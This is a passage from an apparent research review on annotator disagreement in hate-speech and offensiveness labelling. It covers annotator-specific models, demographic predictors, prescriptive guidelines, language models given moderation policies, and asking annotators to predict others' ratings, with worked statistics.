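| None (text only) | 35.5% | 0.53 |
| Average deviation from other annotators | 37.9% | 0.61 |
| Learned vector of 50 numbers | 41.0% | 0.65 |
| ID code placed before the text | 48.7% | 0.70 |

The ID code did best, partly because training in that version also adjusted the language model, which stayed fixed in the other three. Comparing the learned vector with the text-only model is fairer.

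An annotator's average deviation roughly measures their strictness. Used alone, it produced about 60% of the vector's gain on the Wikipedia comments and 45% of its gain on the hate speech ratings. Roughly half of what the vectors captured may therefore have been general strictness, and the rest may have concerned particular kinds of text.

### Learning from a few divisive texts

A classifier with an output or vector for each annotator has nothing to go on when a new person arrives. An earlier paper from the same group, *Controversy and Conformity* by Kanclerz, Figas and colleagues (2021), deals with this by asking new people about a few texts that had divided earlier annotators. The researchers measured how divisive a text was by its entropy, where p is the share of annotators who called it aggressive:

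controversy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A text scores 0 for disagreement if all annotators give it the same label, 0.47 if they split nine to one, and 1 if they split evenly. For example, annotators split evenly on the comment "Do they give out admin rights in cornflake packets now?"

The Rasch model explains why divisive texts are useful for estimating an annotator's threshold. A yes-or-no answer provides information about the threshold in proportion to q × (1 − q), where q is the probability that this annotator says yes. This product is 0.25 when q is 50% and about 0.02 when q is 2%. One comment that Joan is equally likely to flag or not therefore provides as much information about her threshold as roughly 13 comments that she has a 2% chance of flagging.

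The 2021 experiment used the Wikipedia comments and 2,450 annotators. The researchers trained a simple classifier on nine-tenths of the annotators and tested it on the rest. The classifier received the text to be labelled and some of the person's labels for other texts. When those were the four most divisive texts, its F1 score for "aggressive" was 7.3 points higher (out of 100) than with no personal information. With 18 texts, the gain was over 10 points. Randomly chosen texts almost always worked less well. A much simpler version, which used only how often the person had sided with the majority, came within 2.7 points of the best result.

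The gain was largest for the most divisive tenth of the test comments, where F1 rose from 21.3 to 44.0. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if 40% of the labels on those comments were "aggressive", calling every comment aggressive would give an F1 of 57. The text-only classifier scored low because it rarely used the "aggressive" label, and some of the improvement may come just from using it more often for strict annotators.

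The sample also favours the method. Kanclerz and colleagues excluded annotators with few labels and those who had called nothing aggressive in the part of the data used to describe their preferences. This removed 40% of the original 4,053 annotators, including some of the most lenient. Another drawback of divisive texts is that people may disagree about them simply because they are ambiguous, so an annotator's answer could be little more than a guess.

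### Grouping annotators who agree

When each annotator has labelled too few texts to train an individual model, researchers can group annotators who label alike. Belay and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators on the texts both had labelled, and defined the distance between them as 1 − kappa. A clustering algorithm then sorted the annotators into groups, usually three, and each group's majority label for a text became one of that text's training labels.

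They could apply this to 15 of their 40 datasets. In the others every annotator had labelled every text, so each person remained a group of one. These are the results for hate speech, using classifiers with a shared language model and separate outputs:

| Language | Annotators | F1, majority label only | F1, one output per annotator | F1, one output per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 11 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 72.5 |
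| English | 18 | 47.4 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| Igbo | 6 | 83.7 | 88.2 | 84.0 |
| Oromo | 9 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 71.9 |
| Somali | 7 | 50.4 | 61.9 | 59.4 |
| Tigrinya | 8 | 67.8 | 73.3 | 71.1 |

Grouping beat the majority-label classifier in all six languages, but it beat individual outputs in only three. Its average F1 was 72.1, compared with 71.5 for individual outputs. Its advantage was larger (70.4 against 62.3) when the researchers trained a completely separate model for each annotator or group, probably because some annotators had labelled too few examples to train a good model.

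Belay and colleagues combined the outputs by majority vote and compared the result with the original majority label, so these scores do not measure how well the method captures minority views. A grouping could score well while predicting Joan's own labels badly. It is also unclear what the members of each group have in common. They may agree because they share values, are equally strict, or are equally careful.

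### Demographics, opinions or identity

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* compared demographic attributes with personal history, using 111,780 ratings by 5,002 annotators from the Kumar data. The researchers started with a model with one output per annotator, then added a layer shared by everyone in the same demographic group. In a third version, they assigned people to groups at random, keeping the group sizes the same. This version was a control, because extra layers can improve a model even if the groups are arbitrary.

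The demographic layers made no significant difference for any group tested. For women, the average F1 over both labels was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. For men, it was 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar. However, the model already had about 17 of each person's ratings to learn from, so the experiment shows that group membership adds little when a person's past ratings are known. It leaves open whether group membership helps when nothing else is known about the person.

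*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested both situations. The researchers combined five datasets on offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations, with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, to predict individual ratings from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), the annotator's ID number, or both.

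When the test contained new texts but annotators the model had seen in training, demographics improved the predictions, and annotator ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers didn't help further. When the annotators were new, neither kind of information helped noticeably. If the model had learned how a group such as older women tends to rate, it should have predicted the ratings of new annotators in that group better.

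To find out why demographics had helped with familiar annotators, Orlikowski and colleagues compared people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data with people who shared a common combination. Nearly all the improvement was for people with unique combinations. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as surely as an ID number would, and the model can learn her personal habits from it.

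This finding casts doubt on a result from 2023 that seems to favour demographics and opinions. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, also used the Kumar data, with ratings from 0 to 4. Their opinion questions covered technology's effect on people's lives and whether toxic content is a problem, and the survey also asked about annotators' online habits and experience of toxic comments. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings:

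| Information added to the text | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |

Fleisig and colleagues conclude that demographics and opinions can replace IDs, which would protect annotators' privacy. But their version of the data had no IDs, so they created one for each distinct set of answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one person, so a full set of answers was almost an ID. If the same people appeared in the training and test data, the model could have learned their individual habits from these answers, as Llama 3 did.

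The poor result for IDs probably reflects how this model handled numbers. Fleisig and colleagues suggest this, and note that a 2022 system by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, which used IDs and demographics on the same dataset, had an error of only 0.61. To find out whether the opinions themselves are informative, researchers would have to test the model on people whose answers and ratings it was not trained on.

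People also reveal a lot about themselves in what they write. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) studied moral verdicts instead of offensiveness. They used 212,000 verdicts by 13,000 commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 3.6 million of the commenters' other comments in the forum. The researchers predicted each verdict from the post and a sample of the commenter's other comments.

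Five comments on similar subjects gave an F1 of 62.6, compared with 58.1 for five random ones. Using 30 similar comments lowered the score to 59.2. Selecting comments that disclosed a particular kind of information, such as demographics, attitudes or relationships, worked less well than drawing on all comments. The best model was 71.4% accurate, while always answering "not in the wrong" would have been about 70% accurate. The similar comments may have helped because they come from the same forum and may contain the person's verdicts on similar conflicts, which would make them more like past ratings than information about the person's life.

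### When demographics help

The most recent comparison suggests that demographics are more useful for predicting averages than for predicting individuals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, published in October, used POPQUORN, D3CODE and the DICES chatbot conversations. Language models predicted whether a given annotator would find a text offensive. They received either the text alone or the text with the annotator's demographic profile, and in a third condition they also had to reason about how someone with that profile might react. The researchers then compared the predictions with individual labels, with the average label in each demographic group, and with the average over all annotators:

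| Measure | Text only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, F1 (prompted models) | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.426 |
| Individuals, F1 (trained models) | 0.357 | 0.355 | 0.351 |
| Groups, squared error (trained models) | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| All annotators, squared error (trained models) | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

Demographics made little difference to predictions for individuals and slightly lowered the trained models' scores, but they reduced the error for averages. Wang and colleagues explain this by splitting each label into a general reaction to the text, a shift associated with the annotator's profile, and a personal remainder. Averaging over n people divides the variance of the remainder by n but preserves the shift.

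Suppose women are 5 percentage points more likely than average to call a certain post offensive, and the variance that gender doesn't explain is 0.2. Ignoring gender when predicting women's ratings adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the squared error. This raises the error for one woman from 0.2 to 0.2025, which is barely detectable. Averaging the ratings of 50 women reduces the unexplained variance to 0.004, so ignoring gender raises the error for their average from 0.004 to 0.0065.

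The demographic effects were small, which fits this account. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation between labels for the same text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

The large improvement for all annotators together is harder to attribute to knowledge about groups. In 37% of cases, the models without a profile predicted that fewer than 10% of annotators would object to a text, but this was true in only 17% of cases. With a profile, they predicted this in about 26% of cases. Mentioning any particular person may have made the models less confident that everybody would agree. Giving the models shuffled profiles, like the random groups in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, would distinguish between the two explanations.

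### Preference, carelessness and change over time

A learned preference doesn't include the annotator's reason for it, so Joan and a neighbour who dislikes this particular council could have identical vectors after labelling the same posts. The difference would only show up with new material. If Joan is lenient because of her view of free speech, she should also be lenient about insults against a football manager, but the neighbour might not be.

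Estimating a preference precisely also takes more ratings than most annotators provide. Suppose two annotators' thresholds differ by 0.5 on the Rasch scale, a quarter of the gap between Carla and Joan. Even if both were about equally likely to flag or not flag every comment, each would have to answer about 130 yes-or-no questions before the difference was twice its standard error. Annotators rated only 20 comments each in the Kumar data and about 50 in POPQUORN. Estimating separate preferences for politicians, immigrants and disabled people would take about 130 answers per annotator for each target.

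Collecting more ratings does not solve the problem of carelessness. An annotator-specific model will predict the labels of someone who clicks "not offensive" on everything more accurately than it predicts Joan's. Accurate prediction shows that the labels follow a pattern, but that pattern may come from a habit of clicking rather than a judgement about the texts.

Asking annotators to label the same items again, some time later, separates lasting preferences from random slips. If annotators contradict themselves about 25% of the time, as in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, two people with exactly the same preferences will also disagree with each other about 25% of the time, purely by chance. Only disagreement above that level indicates a lasting difference between people:

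lasting share = (disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself) / disagreement between people

In the three datasets that Wang and colleagues used in 2026, pairs of annotators disagreed on 29% to 37% of labels. If each annotator would change 25% of their own labels on seeing the same posts again, lasting differences between annotators would account for only 14% to 32% of the disagreement. The true share could be well outside this range, because the 25% comes from other tasks and people may be more consistent about offensive posts. But without repeated labels, we can't rule out that most of the disagreement in these datasets is noise.

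The gap between the two rounds affects the result. After an hour, annotators may remember their first answers and repeat them, which makes them look more consistent than they are. After a year, some will have changed their minds. To distinguish random slips from changes of opinion, researchers could compare gaps of a week and several months. Slips should be about equally common after both, while changes of opinion should accumulate. Relabelling would not expose an annotator who always clicks "not offensive", because those answers are perfectly consistent. Catching that annotator requires including a few comments that any attentive reader would flag.

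## Written rules that replace the annotator's own opinion

Attitude scales and models of past ratings describe annotators' preferences but don't remove them from the labels. A project that wants one consistent set of labels can try to keep these preferences out by writing down in advance what counts as offensive. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this prescriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. The organisers choose one view, write it into a guideline and ask all annotators to apply it, including those who think it is wrong. Disagreement then means that someone has misapplied the guideline or that it doesn't cover the item. In descriptive annotation, by contrast, the organisers want each annotator's own view, so disagreement is part of the result.

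Many datasets fall between descriptive and prescriptive. Röttger and colleagues ranked 11 English datasets of abusive language from most descriptive to most prescriptive, with those of Sap and Kumar at the descriptive end. A 2016 dataset by Zeerak Talat and Dirk Hovy is in the middle. It has 11 criteria for hate speech, but one is the use of a "problematic" hashtag, and annotators had to decide for themselves which hashtags are problematic. Low agreement in such a dataset is hard to interpret, because annotators may have held different opinions or understood the criterion differently.

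### One post under both approaches

A descriptive project would ask Carla and Joan whether they personally find the council post hateful ("This lot couldn't run a bath. Send them back where they came from."). Carla would say yes, Joan would say no, and both answers would be correct.

For a prescriptive project, somebody first has to write the rules. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, list five decisions that the author of a definition should make. The table applies them to the council post, using an invented guideline:

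| Decision | Rule in the guideline | Council post |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups does the definition protect? | Groups defined by race, religion, national origin or immigration | Immigrants qualify |
| Does it matter whether the group is dominant in society? | No | Nothing to check |
| Does it matter who is speaking? | No, annotators see only the text | Nothing to check |
| What must link the abuse to the group? | A slur, a stereotype or a group characteristic; telling people to go back to another country also counts | "Send them back where they came from" |
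| How serious must the possible consequences be? | At least an insult to the group or a call to exclude it | A call to exclude |

The post meets every condition, so Carla and Joan should both label it as hate speech. Joan still thinks people should be free to write such things, but she only has to check whether the post contains what the rules list.

Whoever writes the guideline now makes the value judgement. Without the clause about going back to another country, the post would contain no explicit reference to a group, and Carla would have to label it as not hateful, against her own opinion. Khurana and colleagues similarly classify "They should lock you up!" as a threat but not hate speech, unless the writer adds a slur that ties the threat to the person's group. The other decisions are just as open to dispute. Belgian criminal law, unlike Dutch law, protects groups defined by language,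 and Dutch law gives politicians extra freedom in political debate.

Annotators still have to use some judgement. One of the original five thought that "where they came from" meant the councillors' previous jobs, and a definition of hate speech can't settle what the writer meant. The annotators of anti-autistic language in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) needed more context for over half of the sentences they found difficult. Annotators also have to judge severity, because "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both call for violence, but to different degrees. Khurana and colleagues expect a good definition to limit disagreement to borderline cases, not eliminate it. They point out that even courts struggle to interpret hate speech laws consistently.

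Most existing definitions leave gaps that annotators have to fill with their own opinions. Khurana and colleagues reviewed 20 English datasets and found that 18 specify the groups they cover, but 14 don't specify what kind of reference to the group a text must contain, and none takes the speaker into account.

### Sixty annotators and three sets of instructions

Röttger and colleagues tested how much difference a detailed guideline makes. They randomly assigned 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the United Kingdom to three groups, each with ten men and ten women. All three groups labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful:

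| Group | Instructions | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The same question, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group's short definition covered abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. Annotators in this group agreed with each other no more than those giving their own opinions, and the tweets that caused disagreement did not differ systematically between the two groups. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. However, only the guideline group's prompt asked annotators to set their personal feelings aside, so that instruction may account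 for some of the difference between the guideline and control groups.

With the detailed guidelines, the share of tweets on which two annotators disagreed fell from 26% to 6%. This was not because the guidelines made nearly every tweet count as harmless. The published kappa values imply that the less common label, presumably "hateful", made up 17% of all labels in the guideline group and 20% to 21% in the other two.

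This is strong evidence that detailed rules can raise agreement, but it comes from one guideline and one corpus, a set of tweets that Thomas Davidson and colleagues published in 2017. The researchers chose only tweets on which the original three annotators had split two to one. An ordinary sample contains more clear cases, so there is less disagreement for a guideline to remove.

Röttger and colleagues did not measure anyone's beliefs, so they cannot show that the guidelines kept beliefs out of the labels. The guidelines may instead have made each person more consistent. If people in the descriptive group contradicted themselves as often as the annotators in Abercrombie's study (around 25% of the time), that alone would account for nearly all of the group's 26% disagreement, leaving little conflict of values for guidelines to remove. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring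 attitudes beforehand and having both groups label the tweets twice.

### Why short definitions change so little

The poor result for the short definition fits earlier evidence. Ross and colleagues showed 25 of their 56 participants Twitter's rule on hateful conduct above every tweet. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.18 and 0.29 for all questions, and the rule did not consistently raise it. The share of participants who called each tweet hate speech with the rule also correlated strongly (0.895) with the share who did so without it. Even the researchers, who knew the published definitions, had reached an alpha of only 0.38 when they labelled tweets themselves.

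The rule's wording helps to explain this. It prohibited users from attacking or threatening people on the basis of characteristics such as race and national origin. One of the researchers' examples of a hard case is "the refugees will live off our money". The rule leaves unclear whether an unfair generalisation is an attack, and whether being a refugee counts as national origin.

In the 21-country study, Davani and colleagues gave half the participants a definition of extremely offensive language as profanity and rude or vulgar language that uses "fighting or hurtful words" to insult a person or group. Regional differences were large both with and without the definition. The F statistic, which is around 1 when regions differ no more than expected by chance, was 15.22 with the definition and 18.95 without it.

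Davani and colleagues conclude that the definition reduced the regional differences, but chance alone could easily produce the difference of 3.7 in F values. By the standard formula, F values of this size with eight regions have standard errors of about 3, so the difference has a standard error of about 4.4. The definition was also unlikely to have much effect, because it described only the top of a five-point scale, and annotators still had to decide which words are hurtful.

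A short definition can still change what people label, even if it doesn't make them agree. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on a related subject in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, asking 354 Americans to rate six news articles each for four kinds of bias, from 1 to 6. For each kind, participants received one of three definitions from the research literature, in a short or a long version. Linguistic bias, for example, could mean slanted word choice, grammar that hides who did something, or demeaning labels. The average ratings under these definitions were 3.77, 3.40 and 2.97. For the other three kinds of bias, the averages differed by 0.34 points or less.

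The length of the definition made almost no difference to the ratings and little difference to agreement, with an alpha of 0.35 for the short versions and 0.40 for the long ones. The longer versions explained the same concept with more examples rather than settling particular hard cases. The question also began with "In my opinion", which invited people to go beyond the definition. Together with the low agreement in Röttger and colleagues' control group, these results suggest that guidelines raise agreement by specifying how to label particular cases. But the experiments do not establish this, because nobody has compared guidelines of equal length with and without such instructions.

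### The same guideline in different hands

Even a guideline that raises agreement overall may leave systematic differences between people with different politics. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, examined this for arguments instead of offensive language. They recruited 1,013 Americans, balanced by gender and between liberals and conservatives, to mark which of 600 sentences about cloning or the minimum wage contained an argument. Each annotator followed one of four guidelines and labelled about ten sentences. The table shows where the groups' labels differed significantly:

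| What counts as an argument | Liberals and conservatives | Women and men | Age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An opinionated claim | no | no | no |
| 2. A claim that clearly supports or opposes something about the topic | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 | no |
| 3. A claim backed by evidence or reasoning | p ≤ 0.0001 | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 |
| 4. Evidence that clearly supports or opposes something about the topic | p ≤ 0.001 | p ≤ 0.001 | p ≤ 0.0001 |

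Political differences were significant under three of the four guidelines. Conservative men in particular marked more sentences as arguments than other groups. Stricter requirements did not reduce these differences, perhaps because deciding what counts as evidence for a higher minimum wage leaves more room for political opinions than deciding whether somebody has made a claim.

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues argue that the complexity of the guidelines does not explain the differences. The table seems to contradict this, since only the least demanding guideline produced no significant differences. They accept that complexity may affect how often people find an argument, but base their claim on agreement between groups and on how well classifiers trained on the labels perform. Their tests also treat about 2,400 labels per guideline as independent, although only about 250 people supplied them.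 As in the original analysis of POPQUORN, this makes group differences look more certain than they are.

Under the first guideline, liberals and conservatives used the label about equally often, but agreement between individuals was low. A rule can therefore remove the average difference between the two groups without making individuals agree about particular sentences.

### Recording the rule instead of the label

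A label alone doesn't reveal whether the annotator used the guideline. Joan might mark the council post as hate speech because it tells people to leave the country, or because she dislikes insults about competence, which the guideline does not cover. Guideline-centred annotation, which Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, propose, deals with this by having annotators record the rules that apply to each text. They never see the labels. Afterwards, the organisers convert the rules into labels with a fixed table:

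text → rules chosen by the annotator → label assigned by the organisers

An annotator might record that the council post "tells people to go back to another country". If a platform later decides that such remarks are acceptable, it can change the conversion table instead of relabelling the text.

Ruggeri and colleagues compared this with ordinary labelling in a study of four people. Two annotators labelled 200 news sentences as subjective or objective with the help of 12 rules, and two others chose only the rules:

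| | Ordinary labelling | Recording rules |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha for labels (first and second 100 sentences) | 0.54, 0.62 | 0.46, 0.58 |
| Krippendorff's alpha for rules | not recorded | 0.29, 0.39 |
| Time per 100 sentences | about 60 minutes | about 150 minutes |

The pair who recorded rules chose different ones for 115 sentences, but gave the same label to 66 of these (57%). Ordinary labelling would have counted those 66 as agreement. The other pair said they increasingly relied on their own criteria during the study and consulted the guideline mainly for difficult sentences. They may have known the rules by heart, but there is no way to tell from their labels.

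Four annotators are too few to show that either method gives better agreement, and two and a half times the labour is a lot of extra work. Hiding the labels may also work less well for offensive language, because an annotator can easily guess that a rule about dehumanising a protected group leads to the label "hateful". If Joan wants to avoid that label, she can choose a milder rule, but the organisers would at least know which rule she had chosen and could discuss it with her.

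### Language models and written policies

Platforms can also include their moderation policy in a language model's instructions. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this approach. When the policy changes, the platform can edit the text instead of collecting new labels. The approach removes the annotators' opinions but not necessarily the tendencies the model acquired from earlier training data.

Definitions often affect language models more than they affect people. Wessel and colleagues gave their definitions of media bias to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models. For linguistic bias, the largest difference in ratings between two definitions was 0.84 points among people and between 1.08 and 1.47 points among the models. The only exception across all four kinds of bias was Llama 3.1 8B, whose ratings of gender bias barely changed. This sensitivity is useful if the definition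 is the right one, but a poorly chosen definition distorts a model's labels more than a person's.

A change in a model's ratings doesn't show that the model applies the rule correctly. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (*Alignment Inertia*, 2026) had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, decide which of 500 tweets from the Davidson corpus to remove, first without a policy and then with one in the prompt. The lenient policy removed only explicit dehumanisation, and the strict one removed all slurs and offensive language. Under the lenient policy, Llama reversed 51% of its original decisions to remove a tweet, and Mistral reversed 73%. Under the strict policy, they reversed 48% and 58% of their original decisions to allow a tweet. Barreto and colleagues regard the unchanged decisions as resistance to the policy.

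However, many of those decisions were right under the new policy too. Llama had originally allowed 127 tweets. The published percentages imply that 99 of these were harmless by the corpus's labels, so even the strict policy gave no reason to remove them. With the policy in its prompt, Llama reversed 61 decisions, and at least 33 of them must have concerned harmless tweets. The prompt's main failing in this case was therefore that Llama applied the policy far too broadly. After further training on examples labelled under the strict policy, Llama removed 22 of the 28 hateful or offensive tweets and only five of the 99 harmless ones. The researchers' measure, the share of decisions reversed, fell from 48% to 21%, even though the second result is much closer to what the policy requires.

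Reclaimed slurs are harder to write rules for, because the same word can express pride or contempt. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. Some of the systems' written policies barely address such posts. ShieldGemma's policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, and WildGuard's hate speech category has no definition. None of the systems reliably matched the community's judgement, and they did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities.

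Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. The task is difficult partly because the answer depends on who is speaking. The human annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but a post by an unknown author often gives no evidence of whether they do. The general-purpose models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, were also far behind the best available by late 2026, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

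Models, like people, can choose the correct label for the wrong reason. Ruggeri and colleagues trained a classifier to match comments with rules about sexism. It correctly flagged 788 comments as sexist but chose the right rule for only 365 of them.

### The case for a single standard

The main argument for prescriptive annotation is consistency. If two users post the same sentence, a platform should treat them alike, whoever labels the posts. Social media companies therefore write long policies (a whistleblower leaked 300 pages of Facebook's in 2021) and need training data that match them. A classifier trained on a mixture of two annotators' opinions would follow neither annotator's view nor the platform's policy.

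Röttger and colleagues add that a written standard makes its values visible. An immigrant organisation that objects to the council post can read the guideline, see that it doesn't cover telling people to go back to another country, and ask for a change. When a label comes from five strangers' opinions, there is no text to object to. But an unpublished guideline is no easier to challenge than the opinions of anonymous annotators.

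Disagreement is also easier to use when each text is supposed to have one correct label. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) ran a pilot study in which annotators classified 500 hateful texts. They disagreed about where harsh criticism ends and dehumanising language begins, among other things, and the researchers then wrote clearer criteria and decision rules for such cases. In a descriptive project, the same disagreement could have been a difference of opinion that the researchers should keep, and they would have had no simple way to recognise a careless annotator.

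Descriptive annotation is also expensive if the labels are supposed to represent a population, because Röttger and colleagues estimate that this takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. Sap and colleagues' first study had that many, but for only 15 posts. With the usual three to five annotators per item, descriptive labels mostly reflect who happened to take part.

### Objections and replies

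Critics can object that a guideline replaces many people's values with its author's. In the worked example, one clause decided how everyone labelled the council post. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in writing them. One reply is that majority voting also overrules minorities, and a rule can protect a group that would lose the vote. If few annotators are immigrants, a clause about telling people to go back to another country may serve immigrants better than a majority vote would.

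Prescriptive labelling loses information about annotators' opinions. If a descriptive project asks annotators for their own views and keeps the individual labels, later researchers can still look up each annotator's view or train a model on it. In a prescriptive dataset, a label shows only how the annotator applied the written rule. That hardly matters to a platform enforcing its policy, but it makes the data useless for studying what people find offensive.

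Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, object to both approaches. They argue that offence is personal but hate is not, because social norms determine which statements express racist or sexist stereotypes. They therefore consider it a mistake to treat every annotator's view of racism as equally valid. But they also doubt that guidelines can make up for missing experience, citing a 2021 study by Larimore and colleagues in which white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at recognising anti-Black racism. By contrast, Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, considers annotators without relevant experience acceptable if the guideline is precise enough.

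The disagreement is partly about facts, and researchers could test that part by giving members and non-members of a targeted group the same detailed guideline and checking whether their labels still differ. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues' results suggest that some difference would remain, although their guidelines concerned arguments and were fairly short. The claim about norms is harder to test. Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that norms have unclear boundaries, and many disputed posts fall near those boundaries. If half a country regards "women need to be protected" as a harmful stereotype and the other half as a compliment, the country's norms do not settle how to label it.

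Instructions can also introduce errors. Bhandari describes a 2023 study by Mihir Parmar and colleagues, who found that crowdworkers copy patterns from the examples in their instructions, and that models trained on the resulting data learn the same patterns. If every example of hate speech in a guideline contained a slur, annotators might overlook the council post, which has none. Agreement would still be high because they would all make the same mistake. Varied examples and a test on posts unlike those in the guideline would reduce this risk.

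A more general objection is that agreement does not prove validity. A rule that any post containing the word "them" is hateful would produce a kappa close to 1 and worthless labels. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators relabelled existing datasets in three languages under a new definition of hate speech. They agreed most on the French texts, with an alpha of 0.74, but their French labels matched the original ones especially poorly, apparently because the original definition was narrower. High agreement shows that people can apply a definition consistently, but not that the definition is right. Supporters of prescriptive annotation can accept this and still regard consistency as necessary, provided that they check the content of the rules separately, for instance with the people the posts target.

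### Choosing by purpose

Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general and recommend choosing one openly, according to what the data are for. Wang and colleagues conclude that combining the answers into a single label makes sense for prescriptive data but removes the variety that a descriptive project set out to collect. Bhandari gives the example of a team studying hatred of sexual minorities. To build a moderation system, the team should write precise rules and show annotators how to label difficult cases. To record a range of views, it should use a broad definition and ask annotators for their opinions.

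A project can also make this choice separately for each part of the definition. Khurana and colleagues suggest fixing some criteria and leaving others open. The guideline for the council post could list the protected groups and let annotators judge how serious the remark is. If annotators then disagreed about whether a group is protected, at least one of them would have misapplied the guideline, but differences in their ratings of seriousness would show how their opinions vary.

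Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest labelling hate and offence separately. Joan could then answer that the council post relies on a stereotype about immigrants but does not offend her. However, reading a rule may lead people to treat the two questions as one, as with hate speech and banning in Ross and colleagues' study. Asking annotators for their personal opinion before showing them the rule, or putting the two questions to different people, would avoid this.

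## Asking annotators to predict other people's ratings

A guideline requires Joan to set her opinion aside and apply a written standard. Organisers can also use public opinion as the standard and ask her to estimate it. Joan first says whether she finds the council post offensive. She then estimates how many people in a described population, such as Canadian adults, would find it offensive, and the organisers use her estimate as the label.

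Suppose Joan doesn't find a post offensive but guesses that 60 out of 100 Canadians would. Carla finds it offensive and guesses 65. Their guesses are close despite their disagreement about the post, because both have spent years hearing what Canadians object to. If most annotators know this much about their compatriots, a handful of predictions could replace the dozens or hundreds of personal judgements otherwise needed for a representative label.

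### Two experiments with Democrats and Republicans

*Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm, 2024) tested this idea in two survey experiments with 1,590 Democrats and Republicans. Participants judged whether statements were arguments and then predicted how others would judge them. The "belief" in the title refers to these predictions rather than to personal beliefs. The researchers defined bias as a systematic difference between the two parties' answers. Liberals and conservatives had differed on a similar task under three of the four definitions in Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues' 2022 study, so there was a political bias to reduce.

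In experiment 1, the gap between the parties' median answers fell from 0.15 for personal judgements to 0.02 for predictions in one comparison, and from 0.14 to 0.01 in another. The spread of the answers roughly halved. Predictions also reduced the bias in experiment 2, although a further analysis showed that some remained.

Predictions vary less than judgements partly because they answer a different question. If 60% of people call a statement an argument, their yes-or-no answers must differ, but perfectly informed people would all predict 60%. The spread can therefore narrow even if annotators are as partisan as before.

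The smaller gap between the parties is harder to explain this way. If switching to predictions had only halved the spread of the answers, the gaps would have fallen to about 0.075 and 0.07. They fell much further, so Democrats and Republicans must have disagreed less about other people's answers than about the statements themselves, even allowing for the smaller spread.

### Predictions as intervals

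Jakobsen and colleagues had annotators give each prediction as an interval, with a lower and an upper limit on the percentage of people who would say yes. The middle of the interval can serve as the label, and its width shows how unsure the annotator is.

Experimental economists have developed a bonus rule that rewards people for choosing such intervals carefully. In its simplest form, it is

bonus = maximum bonus × (1 − width of interval / width of scale)

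if the true figure lies inside the interval, and nothing if it lies outside. Suppose the maximum is $1 and Joan considers these four intervals for the council post, on a scale from 0% to 100%:

| Interval | Bonus if correct | Joan's probability of being correct | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 65% | $0.90 | 45% | $0.41 |
| 50% to 70% | $0.80 | 70% | $0.56 |
| 40% to 80% | $0.60 | 90% | $0.54 |
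| 0% to 100% | $0 | 100% | $0 |

Joan does best with the interval from 50% to 70%. A narrower interval would pay more if it contained the answer, but it is likely to miss, while one covering the whole scale is certain to contain the answer but pays nothing. If she were less sure of her guess, a wider interval would be better. Under this rule, people who dislike risk or are indifferent to it choose an interval that they think has at least an even chance of containing the answer. Other versions raise the bracket to a power, which makes the penalty for a wide interval milder or harsher.

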